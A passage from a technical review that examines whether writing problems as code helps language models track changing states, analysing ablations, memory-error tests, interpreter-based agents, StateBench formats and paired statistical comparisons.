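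The biggest gain was on BoardgameQA-3, where GPT-3.5 scored 27.77 with text prompts and 50.29 with code prompts. Random guessing among three equally common answers would score about 33. With text prompts, GPT-3.5 answered "not enough information" far too often, which Puerto and colleagues suspect was a result of its training to be cautious. Code prompts may have helped partly by making it commit to an answer. The low text score also depended on the solved examples in the prompt. On a separate set of questions, GPT-3.5's text score on BoardgameQA-3 averaged 31.5 over two choices of examples, with a standard deviation of 13.4. For code prompts, the average was 47.6 and the standard deviation 2.7. The steadier results with code are useful, but the variation in the text scores makes the exact size of the gain hard to trust.

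However large the gain, these questions hardly test state tracking. *ConditionalQA* (2021) gives the model a document about a British public policy, a description of someone's situation and a question. In one example, two children have lived with a relative for four years, and the relative asks how long a court will take to respond to an application to become their guardian. Nothing in the story changes their situation. ShARC uses rules from government websites in a similar way. The rules in *BoardgameQA* (2023) can contradict each other, but stated preferences between the rules, not the order of events, determine which conclusion holds.

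A variable in such a problem mostly goes from unknown to true or false and stays there. In StateBench's terms, this is a write-once problem, the easiest of the four kinds. The hard part is finding the rules that apply and chaining them together, which the code prompts probably help with. The results don't show that code would help a model track a book as it moves from box to box. GPT-3.5 did make fewer mistakes about individual variables partway through its reasoning with code, but those variables were the same kind of unchanging fact.

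They also checked the translations by hand, reading ten per model from each set of questions. The table gives the number that were perfect:

| Model | BoardgameQA | ShARC | ConditionalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Mixtral | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 6 | 4 |

That is 70 perfect translations out of 90, but each cell has only ten examples, and eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The BoardgameQA examples all came from the dataset's simplest version, whose rules are already close to formal logic.

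Both mistakes from the coin story occurred. Both of GPT-3.5's faulty ConditionalQA translations and all four of Mixtral's lacked an "if". In a ShARC problem, Mixtral assigned true or false to variables that should have stayed `None`. This is serious when "not enough information" is a possible answer, because it turns a missing fact into a definite one. Mistral sometimes wrote no code and only copied the text as comments.

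Translation quality may explain part of the pattern in the scores. Code prompts did best on BoardgameQA, where the checked translations were perfect, and gained little or lost points on ConditionalQA, where the translations were worst. ShARC doesn't fit this explanation, because GPT-3.5 translated nine of the ten checked examples perfectly but lost nearly eight points with code, while Mistral translated six perfectly and gained more than six points.

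The comments provide some protection, since a model can still use the condition in a comment such as "If the jar holds more than ten coins" when the line of code below it is unconditional. The extra step also makes each question more expensive. With GPT-3.5, a question cost four times as much with code prompts as with text prompts on ConditionalQA, and about eight times as much on ShARC.

### Running the program instead

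Many systems leave the tracking to an interpreter, which runs the program the model wrote. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured how much running the program contributes. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote programs for 1,113 problems in arithmetic, sorting, graphs and similar areas. In one condition the model worked through its program in words and gave the answer, and in the other Python ran the same program.

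The models solved 17.4% of the problems when they worked through the code themselves, about the same as when they reasoned in prose, and 48.8% when Python ran the code. Python's answer was right and the model's wrong in 33.1% of cases, and the reverse was true in 1.6%. The models' own execution was clearly the weak point. These problems test more than state tracking, but executing code without an interpreter depends heavily on it.

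Even so, Python gave a wrong answer or no answer in about half the cases, presumably mostly because the program itself was wrong. If the interpreter ran the coin program without the "if" line, it would report 0 and ignore the comment that contains the missing condition. Running the code removes tracking errors but leaves no chance to correct translation errors, so it helps most when the translation is easy and the chain of changes is long.

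For tasks that go on for many turns, the interpreter can keep its variables between one request and the next. Ran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CaveAgent*, built an agent around a Python session that stays open. At each turn t, the model writes some code c(t), and the session updates its stored variables:

S(t) = Exec(c(t), S(t−1))

This has the same form as the update in a recurrent neural network, except that S is a set of Python variables outside the model. If a user set the thermostat to 19 degrees thirty turns ago, the model can get the current value by running `print(thermostat.temperature)` instead of remembering it or finding it in the conversation. The code has to print the value because the model has no other access to the variables in the session.

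Ran and colleagues compared CaveAgent with ordinary function calling, where the model sends one structured request at a time and reads the results as text. They tested both on Tau²-bench, which simulates airline and retail customers. CaveAgent scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and business. The largest gain was for Qwen3-Coder, a code-trained model with 30 billion parameters, which completed 54.7% of retail tasks with CaveAgent and 41.2% with function calling. Several of the airline gains were no larger than the variation between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with CaveAgent on airline tasks. The two designs differ both in how the model issues commands and in where the data stays, so stored variables may not account for the whole gain.

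In a separate test that came closer to state tracking, four models had to read and update between 5 and 25 variables. The researchers checked the values directly in the Python session instead of asking the model for them. Three models made no mistakes at any number of variables, and the fourth, Qwen3-Coder, averaged 90.9%. In two 40-turn scenarios, one about household devices and one about a bank account, averages ranged from 81.3% for Qwen3-Coder to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Python keeps each value until it is changed, so the remaining errors presumably came from updates that the models wrote incorrectly or left out. The researchers didn't test any model on the same tasks without the Python session, so it is unclear how much the session helped.

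## Finding which part of a code prompt helps

A code prompt differs from a text prompt in several ways. It uses programming syntax, breaks long sentences into short statements and gives each fact a named variable. The model also has to go over the whole problem an extra time to write the code. Any of these differences could explain why code prompts raised GPT-3.5's scores by up to 22.52 points. To separate their effects, Puerto and colleagues ran *ablations*, experiments that change or remove one feature and measure how far the score falls.

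### Five weakened code prompts

The full code prompt keeps each original sentence as a comment and puts the code below it. The table shows, in simplified form, how the five ablations change the rule about a dead person's estate, "You can apply if you are 18 or over and the closest living relative."

| Version | What the model reads for this rule | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Full code prompt | The sentence, then `if age >= 18 and closest_relative: can_apply = True` | |
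| Atomic statements | The sentence, then "There is a minimum age. The minimum age is 18. The applicant is a relative." | Are short, simple sentences enough? |
| Back-translated code | The sentence, then "If you are 18 or over and you are the closest living relative, you can apply." | Is clear logic enough without code notation? |
| Anonymous names | The sentence, then `if var_1 >= 18 and var_2: var_3 = True` | Do the names matter? |
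| Random code | The sentence, then code from another problem, such as `if property_value_fell: can_claim = True` | Would any code do? |
| No comments | The code without the sentence | Can code replace the English? |

GPT-3.5 answered each version once. The next table gives the points it lost compared with the full code prompt. The last row shows how many points lower plain text prompts scored than code prompts on the same sets of questions, averaged over two choices of solved examples. That difference is roughly the gain from code that the other versions could lose.

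| Version | ConditionalQA | BoardgameQA-1 | BoardgameQA-2 | BoardgameQA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic statements | 2.66 | 4.37 | 8.72 | 19.26 |
| Back-translated code | 4.72 | 1.43 | 5.39 | 3.68 |
| Anonymous names | 1.62 | 6.60 | 4.80 | 4.00 |
| Random code | 3.40 | 7.40 | 9.20 | 9.80 |
| No comments | 14.02 (yes/no questions only) | 16.70 | 16.20 | 5.20 |
| Plain text prompt | 1.10 | 15.44 | 22.14 | 16.07 |

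On ConditionalQA, code prompts beat text prompts by only about one point, so there is little gain to explain. The BoardgameQA columns are more informative, but their "code" looks more like formulas in logic and isn't Python. A typical line is `rule1() = difficulty_finding_food(amberjack) => remove_piece(amberjack, carp)`.

### Simpler sentences and clearer logic

Atomic statements did worse than code on all four sets, so shorter sentences can't fully explain why code helps. The loss of 19.26 points on BoardgameQA-3 probably exaggerates the difference. It is larger than the entire gain from code, which suggests that the rewritten problems were harder than the original text. Puerto and colleagues suspect the same. They borrowed a method for splitting up Wikipedia-style prose, but BoardgameQA's facts are already minimal, and splitting them further can make it hard to see who did what to whom.

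Back-translating a code prompt into English comes closest to isolating the effect of the code notation. Each variable becomes a line such as "Key entity: husband pass away", and each "if" block becomes an English conditional. The result is often clearer than the original text. For example, one BoardgameQA rule begins with a warning to be careful and ends with the remark that this may or may not be problematic, while its back-translated version is a plain "if ... then" sentence.

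On the three BoardgameQA sets, translating the code prompts back into English lowered scores by 3.5 points on average. Code had raised scores by about 18 points on average, so roughly four-fifths of the gain remained. Puerto and colleagues conclude from the losses that code syntax contributes directly to performance, but their numbers support only a small contribution.

The same ablation gave similar results on two open models. Mistral 7B lost between 2.70 and 5.97 points on the BoardgameQA sets, and Mixtral lost about 3 points on two of them and gained 0.90 on the third. Across the three models, code notation scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, and its average advantage over all ten was 3.3 points. No single comparison is convincing, because GPT-3.5's score with the full code prompt varied with the choice of solved examples, with a standard deviation between 1.09 and 4.06 points. Code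 notation probably adds a few points on these questions, but most of the code prompt's benefit comes from content that English can also express.

Tong and colleagues found something similar in a study of written reasoning. Three models translated programs for algorithmic problems into English, then answered with the English version in the prompt. They did about as well as with reasoning they had written in English from the start, and better than with the question alone.

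### Names, relevance and comments

Replacing meaningful names with placeholders lowered GPT-3.5's scores by 1.62 to 6.60 points. This may understate how much names help, since the original sentence remained as a comment and the model could use it to work out what `var_1` stood for.

Variable names also affect how well models predict what real programs do, even though renaming a variable doesn't change a program's result. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested this on 96 solutions to programming-contest problems. GPT-4o predicted the output correctly in 82.9% of cases with the original names, 82.3% with names that suggested the wrong behaviour, 75.5% with placeholders, and 68.7% with names that were hard to tell apart, such as long strings of similar characters. All four models in the study did better with misleading names than with similar-looking ones on these programs,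 so telling variables apart seems to matter more than what their names mean. The pattern was mixed on a set of 37 longer programs.

Part of the drop comes from models no longer recalling familiar programs. Le and colleagues changed the inputs and counted how often models still gave the output for the original input. Llama 4 Maverick did this 9 times on the contest programs with the original names, 5 times with confusable names and 3 times with misleading ones. A program that a model has just written from a new story is unlikely to trigger such recall, but a state-tracking test in code should still use names that are easy to tell apart so that it doesn't also measure binding.

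The random-code ablation tests whether code improves a model's reasoning regardless of what the code is about. That can't be the full explanation, because random code scored below relevant code everywhere. Puerto and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 identified the random code as irrelevant and relied on the comments instead. They note that on ConditionalQA and BoardgameQA-1, random code lowered scores by about as much as the gap between text and code prompts. For BoardgameQA-1, that is true only of the gap on the final test questions, which was 7.52 points. On the questions used in the ablation, the gap was 15.44 points.

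By that comparison, prompts with irrelevant code still beat plain text by about 6 to 13 points on BoardgameQA, so relevant code can't explain that part of the gain. One possible cause is the instruction at the top of the prompt. In the published BoardgameQA examples, the code version tells the model that it may use a rule only if it knows that the rule's condition holds, and the text version doesn't. This instruction doesn't depend on code notation, and the ablated prompts presumably kept it. The model's written reasoning may also have differed between code and text prompts. According to the main text, models reason in English under both kinds of prompt, but the paper's formulas for BoardgameQA convert the reasoning in the solved examples to code.

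The advantage of code over text also depends on the number of solved examples. For GPT-3.5, it was largest with one example for each possible answer and shrank with two or three, although code with one example still beat text with three. With two examples per answer, Mixtral scored 65.49 on BoardgameQA-1 with text and 58.44 with code. Code prompts therefore probably help partly by giving guidance about the task, which more examples can also provide.

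A separate set of ablations comes from Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting and Improving the Causal Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*. In one of their tasks, a model rewrites the ending of a short story after one event in it has changed. The code prompt represents each event as a function and links them with "if" and "elif" (else-if) branches. The score, called BLEU, measures overlap with endings written by people. Codex's results were:

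| Code prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, in Python | 66.8 |
| Anonymous function names | 65.4 |
| The same prompt in Java | 71.1 |
| Events in a plain sequence, without branches | 43.4 |
| Anonymous names, with events in the wrong places in the branches | 16.0 |

Codex's performance depended little on the names and was slightly better in Java, but it depended heavily on how the branches connected the events. This fits the back-translation result, where most of the gain also remained after a change of notation. The steep drop in the last row doesn't show that code expresses these connections better than English does, because an English prompt that mixed up causes and effects would probably also cause errors.

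Removing the comments lowered GPT-3.5's score more than any other change on three of the four sets. On BoardgameQA-1 the score fell 16.70 points, more than the whole gain from code, so the code without comments did no better than plain text. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the drop, since the researchers checked that set by hand and found no faults. Similarly, *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions* (2023) reports that CodeGen 2B, a small model for code, scored 0.012 to 0.031 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) on all eight measures when its pseudo-code instructions had no comments or descriptions.

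The effect of removing comments varies a lot between models. Mistral lost 29.21 points on BoardgameQA-3, while Mixtral gained 5.38. For GPT-3.5, at least, the best results came from combining code and English, so those prompts stated each problem twice.

### The extra pass over the problem

None of the ablations isolates the effect of this second statement. The atomic statements and the back-translated code also follow the original sentence, and a model also had to read the text to write them. The simplest control would be to give the model the original problem twice, word for word.

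Repetition can help because each token in a transformer can use information only from earlier tokens. When a story comes before its question, the model processes every sentence before reading which entity the question is about. In a second copy, each sentence comes after the question, so the model can process "move the book into Box 2" after reading that the question is about Box 2.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested seven models on standard question sets and two simple tasks of their own. When the models answered without writing out steps, repeating the prompt helped significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and task and never hurt significantly. Asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. Adding periods to make the prompt equally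 long didn't help, so the added text has to contain the problem.

When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 combinations and hurt in one. Most of the code-prompt experiments asked for written reasoning, so plain repetition would probably explain little of their gain. It could explain much more in a test where models answer without written reasoning. The effect also may not carry over to a new model. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) found that the benefit of repeating a question held up only for Llama 3 models, although earlier work had reported it for GPT models too.

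### The memory-error test

Puerto and colleagues also tried to measure tracking directly, and their results are the most direct evidence that code-style input improves it. They stopped GPT-3.5 after each line of its step-by-step reasoning and asked it about every key entity in the problem. In the question about guardianship, for example, they asked after the first step whether the children had lived with the speaker for the last four years. They counted every wrong answer as a memory error.

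The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. It separates problems by whether the model's final answer was right, because a good measure of memory should show more errors on the problems the model got wrong.

| Questions | Text, final answer right | Code, final answer right | Text, final answer wrong | Code, final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConditionalQA | 71.08 | 4.39 | 60.79 | 11.39 |
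| BoardgameQA-1 | 39.33 | 8.84 | 51.65 | 22.12 |
| BoardgameQA-2 | 44.79 | 15.04 | 52.54 | 24.75 |
| BoardgameQA-3 | 54.01 | 14.21 | 52.13 | 16.98 |

On problems with a correct final answer, error rates were 30 to 67 percentage points lower with code prompts. The samples were small, with 20 to 50 problems per set or group and many questions about each problem, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. It is less clear what the errors measure.

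They don't measure how well a model tracks changing states, because the facts in these problems stay fixed. *BoardgameQA* gives its starting facts priority over any conclusion from the rules. A model can therefore get a perfect score by repeating the opening description.

The questions were also worded differently in the text and code conditions. For ConditionalQA, the text condition asked "is it true that" followed by a fact, and the code condition asked for the value of a variable. The entities for text prompts were short facts, which a separate step split out of the speaker's description, while the entities for code prompts were the variables in the translation. A variable's value is written next to its name, so the model could often answer the code question by copying. For BoardgameQA, the main text describes the same difference in wording, but the appendix gives one "is it true that"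 question for both conditions. Uncertainty about the effect of these differences matters most for ConditionalQA, which has by far the largest gap.

Yes/no questions can distort a model's answers even when it knows the facts. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then in yes/no form. In English, the yes/no form produced between 31% and 203% more answers equivalent to "no". For four of the five models, "no" also became more common when the question was whether they *disagreed*, so these models favoured the word "no" more than the opinion it expressed. GPT-3.5 was not among them, but it answered "not enough information" too often with text prompts.

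Such a habit would cause many errors here, because the facts come from the problem itself and the right answer to "is it true that" is presumably almost always yes. GPT-3.5's error rate on ConditionalQA was 71.08%, higher than the 67% that random guessing among "true", "false" and "unknown" would give. A model that had only lost track of the facts would do about as well as guessing. The higher error rate suggests a preference for the wrong answer, especially since the facts were still in the prompt and the model went on to answer these same problems correctly.

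The most serious doubt about the test is that, with text prompts, GPT-3.5 made more memory errors on problems it solved than on problems it failed, both on ConditionalQA and, by a small margin, on BoardgameQA-3. Puerto and colleagues mention the first exception but not the second. They still treat the test as a reasonable stand-in for the model's memory, and with code prompts the model did make more errors on the problems it failed, as expected, on all four datasets. But with text prompts, the errors are a poor measure of what the model needs to know to reach its answer, and comparing the two kinds of prompt requires the test to measure the same thing for both.

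Mixtral's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that better memory explains the gains. On problems it answered correctly, its memory errors rose with code prompts, from 70.8% to 77.6% on BoardgameQA-2 and from 65.2% to 80.4% on BoardgameQA-3, yet its scores on the test questions of both sets improved. The researchers consider the memory test unreliable for Mixtral because the error rates are so high and are lower on problems with a wrong final answer. That is a fair objection, but GPT-3.5's text results on ConditionalQA show the same pattern. Mistral couldn't follow the memory test at all.

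The test does support the narrower claim that GPT-3.5 reports a problem's stated facts more reliably when it reads them as variables. This could help with long chains of conditions, and it might also help with tracking, but the experiment can't show that.

### A control that would settle it

A better version of the test would use problems whose states change, such as the coin story from the previous section, where the number of coins in the jar changes while the tin stays empty. A program can generate many such stories, print each one as text and as code, and record the correct state after every sentence, so both conditions would use the same list of entities.

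The question should be identical in both conditions and ask about a specific point in the story, for example "How many coins are in the jar after the third sentence?" Asking for the number "now" would be ambiguous, since the model has read the whole story but its reasoning may have reached only the second sentence. An open question also avoids a bias towards answering "no" or "unknown". Questions about the tin would show how often the model has trouble with the wording or the answer format, and questions about the jar would test tracking. A model that repeats the starting state would always be right about the tin, but would be right about the jar only after the first sentence.

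To measure the effect of wording, the tester could ask half the questions as "What is the value of `jar` after the third sentence?" under both kinds of prompt. If most of the advantage of code depends on the question's wording rather than the prompt's format, the original gap came largely from the wording. Both prompts should have the same instructions, and a third condition should present the plain text twice. The comparison should include every problem in both conditions, since splitting them by final answer compares the problems the model solved with text prompts to a different set it solved with code prompts. Testing several sets of solved examples and more than one model would show whether the difference is stable. If code prompts still produced fewer errors about the jar, and no fewer about the tin, that would be good evidence that the format helps a model follow changes.

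## Comparing code and plain text on the same problem

Suppose a model solves 75% of a set of problems when they are written as code and 67% when they are written in English. The gap could come from the notation, but it could also come from different instructions, a longer prompt, a hint in the translation, or luck. A tester can check for luck when analyzing the results, but has to control for instructions, prompt length and hints when writing the two versions.

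### Making the two versions match

As with the coin stories, the safest approach is to have one program generate each problem and print both the code and plain-text versions. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for rewriting a problem, which also suit these matched pairs. The new version must keep the meaning, keep the constraints and the goal, accept the same answers in the same form, and not reveal the answer or any intermediate result the solver would have to work out.

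Code can easily break the last condition, as the Python version of the box problem did by showing where the book was. "Ana gives Bo 3 pears" is one sentence, but a typical translation has a separate line for each person's total, and in a problem with forty exchanges this help adds up. To separate it from the notation, a tester can print every problem in four ways:

| | Plain text | Code |
|---|---|---|
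| One statement per exchange | Ana gives Bo 3 pears. | `give(ana, bo, 3)` |
| One statement per change | Ana has 3 fewer pears. Bo has 3 more. | `ana = ana - 3` / `bo = bo + 3` |

Comparing the cells in one row shows the effect of the notation, and comparing the cells in one column shows the effect of spelling out each change. Comparing only the top left cell with the bottom right one doesn't separate the two effects.

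Both versions should also use the same instructions, question and answer format. Puerto and colleagues found that Mistral 7B never answered "not enough information" on the easiest BoardgameQA set with text prompts, but did with code prompts. Because the prompt format can change which answers a model favours, tests with fixed answer options should compare how often the model picks each one under each prompt format.

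Length can affect the comparison because models make more mistakes on longer inputs. Code and prose versions of a problem rarely have the same number of tokens, and either can be longer. A tester can choose wordings of about the same length, or at least report the token counts and check whether the difference in accuracy tracks the difference in length.

The model should also be allowed to write out steps for both the code and the plain text, since steps alone can raise its score, and the tester should check whether it writes them. In tests on programs alone, La Malfa and colleagues noticed that most errors came from responses that gave only the final result, without a trace of the program. This happened in more than 95% of cases with GPT-4.

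### Counting the pairs

Here is an invented result for 200 problems that a model has answered in both formats:

| | Right in plain text | Wrong in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Right as code | 120 | 30 |
| Wrong as code | 14 | 36 |

The model solved 150 problems as code (75%) and 134 in plain text (67%). On 156 problems the format made no difference to the outcome, so these say nothing about which format is better. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the other 44, the *discordant pairs*. If the format had no effect, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour code as text, and we would expect about 22 of each. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

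χ² = (30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 256 / 44 ≈ 5.8

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, meaning a split at least this uneven would occur about 16 times in 1,000 if the format had no effect. An exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities gives 0.023 and is the better choice when there are few discordant pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 14 points, so code probably helps here, but how much is very uncertain.

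Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the tester had treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 200 problems, the p-value would have been about 0.08, and the gap could plausibly have been due to chance. The two percentages alone aren't enough to run the paired test. If the model had solved 100 problems in both formats, 50 only as code, 34 only as text and 16 in neither, the scores would still be 75% and 67%, but McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.08. A published comparison should therefore include all four counts.

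Two hundred problems are also slightly too few to reliably detect a gap of this size. If the share of discordant pairs stays the same, a test needs about 270 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points, and nearly 1,100 for a gap of 4 points.

McNemar's test assumes that every problem is a separate piece of evidence, which is often false when a generator produces them. The box benchmark asks 91 questions about each scenario, and a model that loses one object can get several of them wrong. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, showed how much this can matter. They re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with 50 variants of each of 100 questions. Its creators had reported that models consistently did worse on the variants than on the original questions. Długosz and colleagues tested 20 open models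 with a statistical model that allows each question its own level of difficulty:

log-odds(correct) = a + b · variant + u(question)

Here a is the baseline, b is the effect of using a variant instead of the original, and u adjusts for the question the variant came from. The uncertainty in b was estimated by repeatedly resampling whole questions, together with all their variants. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. In a comparison of code and text, format replaces variant, and the tester should resample whole scenarios.

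Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original questions, although the variants' creators had claimed otherwise. After they controlled for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. This problem can't arise when a generator produces both the code and the plain text from the same record.

They then gave the eight models four other prompt layouts, two in prose and two that asked for Python code, which an interpreter ran. For five models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the four. A result that holds for only one layout is weak evidence about a model. Comparing one code prompt with one text prompt has the same weakness, so a fair test needs several wordings of each format.

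Trying several wordings and reporting only the best result overstates a model's accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on rewritten problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 43.7% of problems in their original wording. The score rose to 54.8% when a problem counted as solved if any of six attempts at that wording succeeded. It rose to 60.3% when the six attempts were one at the original and one at each of five free paraphrases, even though the paraphrases on their own did worse than the original. Across eight models, picking the best rewrite for each problem after seeing the results added 27.6 points to the average score. When GPT-4o chose a rewrite without knowing the results, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the problems it chose to rewrite.

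None of those rewrites used code, but comparing a code prompt refined over several attempts with the first text prompt tried creates a milder form of the same bias. Each format should get the same number of wordings, and the tester should either average over them or choose one on separate problems before the test. Testing many models adds a similar risk, since a 5% threshold produces about one false positive for every 20 models when there is no real effect. A correction such as Holm–Bonferroni addresses this by setting a stricter threshold when there are several tests.

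### Goods and boxes in two formats

La Malfa and colleagues compared code and prose versions of problems that ask how many goods one person has after a series of exchanges between people. The code version, which they call a straight-line program, declares variables and then adds to and subtracts from them. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on problems with 10 to 50 operations, with three runs of 30 problems for each length. The models could reason in writing but had no code interpreter.

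GPT-4 did better on the prose, while GPT-4o did better on the code, with a gap on the problems with many operations. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did better on the code. The better format therefore depended on the model, even within one experiment using the same two formats. With 90 problems per length, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so only the larger gaps are informative.

The study's main aim was to show that code problems, which are easy to generate, can stand in for prose problems, not to find the better format. Performance in the two formats was strongly correlated as the number of operations grew, which is useful for predicting how long a problem can get before a model starts to struggle. But the correlation doesn't show which format gives higher accuracy. If accuracy falls with length in both, the two will be correlated even if one is always 20 points higher.

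They also made a code version of Kim and Schuster's box problems, in which each change to an object's state became a variable assignment. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did very well in both formats, but Llama 3.1 405B did much better with code than with plain text. This is the closest published match to this report's question, since the task tests only entity tracking and the models did not execute any code.

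The GPT models had probably memorised some of the published prose problems, which could have raised their prose scores and hidden an advantage for code. Both also scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference. Llama's gap could come from the code notation itself or from assignments that state explicitly what the prose only implies. Testing prose that states the same information explicitly would help separate these two explanations.

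The errors that GPT-4o made on the prose exchanges give some support to the second explanation. La Malfa and colleagues read its wrong answers and found these problems:

- It took goods from one person without adding them to the other's total.
- It forgot to set a person's total to zero after that person gave everything away.
- It merged consecutive actions, such as two purchases.
- It made slips in arithmetic, or went back to an earlier wrong total.
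- It stopped partway through and answered without the remaining steps.

Code with a separate line for each change makes the first mistake harder, because the model can't overlook half of an exchange without skipping a line. The other mistakes can occur in any notation. GPT-4o also mishandled variables that had gone back to zero in code, sometimes using the old value instead. A short invented program shows how this can happen:

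```python
x = 5
y = -6
x = y
x -= x
x -= y
```

The fourth line subtracts x from itself, which leaves zero, so the last line makes x equal to 6. A model that still uses the old value of −6 for x gets 0 instead. The researchers' tests on code alone also include programs with negative numbers, which have no natural counterpart in these stories because a person can't own a negative number of apples. A generator for matched pairs therefore has to keep every amount at zero or above.

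A harder version of the exchange problem mixed in operations that had no effect on the answer. Llama 3.1 405B again did better on code at every length. GPT-4o had done better on code when every operation was of the simpler kind, but here it did well only on short programs, and its accuracy on code fell to zero as they got longer. Its written reasoning often stopped before the last line of the program. Results were also mixed for other pairs of code and text problems. Models did worse on word problems with repeated calculations than on the equivalent nested loops, and their results on ranking and sorting tasks differed from model to model.

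### One problem in six wordings

StateBench, the benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, prints each of its problems in six formats, at each of its four levels of difficulty. Its published examples all describe the same sequence of changes. This is how each one copies the value of one variable into a temporary variable:

| Format | The same step |
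|---|---|
| Code | `TMP <- b;` |
| Spreadsheet | Copy the current contents of cell B1 into scratch cell. |
| Painted cubes | Paint mixing cube the same color as cube 2. |
| People in rooms | Taylor moves to Bob's current location. |
| Status lights | Set buffer light to the color currently displayed by light B. |
| Sentences among filler | The special magic number for temporary becomes the number currently assigned to silver. |

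In the people format, Taylor acts as the temporary variable. For Alice and Carol to swap rooms, Taylor goes to Alice's room, Alice goes to Carol's, and Carol goes to wherever Taylor is. The filler format imitates the long-text benchmark RULER, which hides facts about "magic numbers" among sentences from an unrelated essay.

On write-once problems, the easiest kind, in which no value ever changes, small models trained on general text were close to perfect in the filler format and close to chance (20%) in the spreadsheet format. The models with 7 billion parameters also handled longer write-once problems better in the filler format. Both formats are in English.

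The reason for the gap is unclear. Text like RULER's may be common in training data, or the names may be easier to tell apart, since "silver" and "crimson" have less in common than "B1" and "D1". The difference between the two English wordings was larger than most of the differences between code and English in this field, so if one code prompt beats one text prompt, the tester may have picked a poor text prompt. Almost any code format would have looked good compared with the spreadsheet wording.

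StateBench's own code format has a possible fault. The assignments in its published example lead to one set of final values, but the example's last line gives another:

| Variable | Value from the assignments | Value in the last line |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 9 |
| b | 59 | 58 |
| c | 38 | 37 |
| d | 11 | 10 |
| TMP | 59 | 58 |

Every printed answer is one too low. The spreadsheet example uses the same starting numbers and gives the correct answers. All the numbers in Petty and colleagues' diagram of the problem are one lower than in the code, so the program that printed the example probably added one to the assignments but not to the answers. They don't say whether the evaluation data contain the same mistake.

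If they do, the main results for the open models would hardly change, because these use each model's best score across the six formats. But a comparison of formats would be unfair to code. None of the five options would be correct, so a model would have to pick the closest one. If a model had to write out the final state itself, its correct answers would be marked wrong. Anyone who uses the data to compare formats can check this quickly by running the assignments in a short script and comparing the results with the dataset's answers.

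### Code and text on other tasks

Doubts about a general advantage for code go back at least to *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts* (Zhang, Dugan and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared code and text prompts on 12 tasks, including answering questions, judging the tone of reviews and summarising news, without running the code. It tested GPT-3, the Codex model code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-002, which is code-davinci-002 with further training on examples of people following instructions.

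They took the text prompts from an existing collection where possible and wrote four code prompts for each task, ranging from plain variables with generic names to a full Python class. No code style was best on every task, and on two tasks the best and worst styles differed by nearly 14 points. Meaningful variable names with explanatory comments did best on average, so they used that style for the main comparison. This slightly favoured code, because they had tried four code prompts for each task and only one text prompt.

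Code still lost on most tasks. The Codex model did better with code on 3 of the 12 tasks and text-davinci-002 on 5. The table gives the code score minus the text score on five of them, in points:

| Task | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | +10.9 | +9.8 |
| Putting two steps of a plan in order (wikiHow) | +10.5 | +7.3 |
| Matching a step to a goal (wikiHow) | −2.6 | −0.4 |
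| Predicting how entities change in a procedure (OpenPI) | −1.0 | −4.3 |
| Answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA) | −2.1 | −14.0 |

The two wikiHow tasks come from the same articles, but code helped with only one, which makes it hard to predict where code will help. Part of the gain on the ordering task may come from the answer format. The text prompt ends with "The first thing to do is", while the code prompt requires a list with both steps in order.

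OpenPI is the only one of the 12 tasks that involves changing states, and code did slightly worse on it. The test used 111 examples and scored answers by shared words, so the result is weak evidence against code, but it doesn't support the idea that code helps with state tracking in particular. OpenAI withdrew general access to code-davinci-002 around the time of the study, so most researchers couldn't repeat the experiment.

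The study in which Tong and colleagues had models work through their own programs also included a condition that forbade code and asked for reasoning in prose. This varied the form of the *reasoning* instead of the form of the problem, which was in English both times. On the same 1,113 problems, simulated code was ahead of prose by a negligible margin. The paired difference was 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.61. The results for each model were:

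| Model | Prose reasoning | Simulated code | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 23.6% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 18.1% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7% | 20.5% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1% | 12.9% | 0.007 |
| Codestral | 15.0% | 15.8% | 0.03 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7% | 13.2% | 0.13 |

After a correction for testing six models, only GPT-4o mini still shows a significant difference, and it does better with prose. Even that result is doubtful, because these tests count each problem three times, once per run. The interval for all the models together is more reliable because it comes from resampling whole problems.

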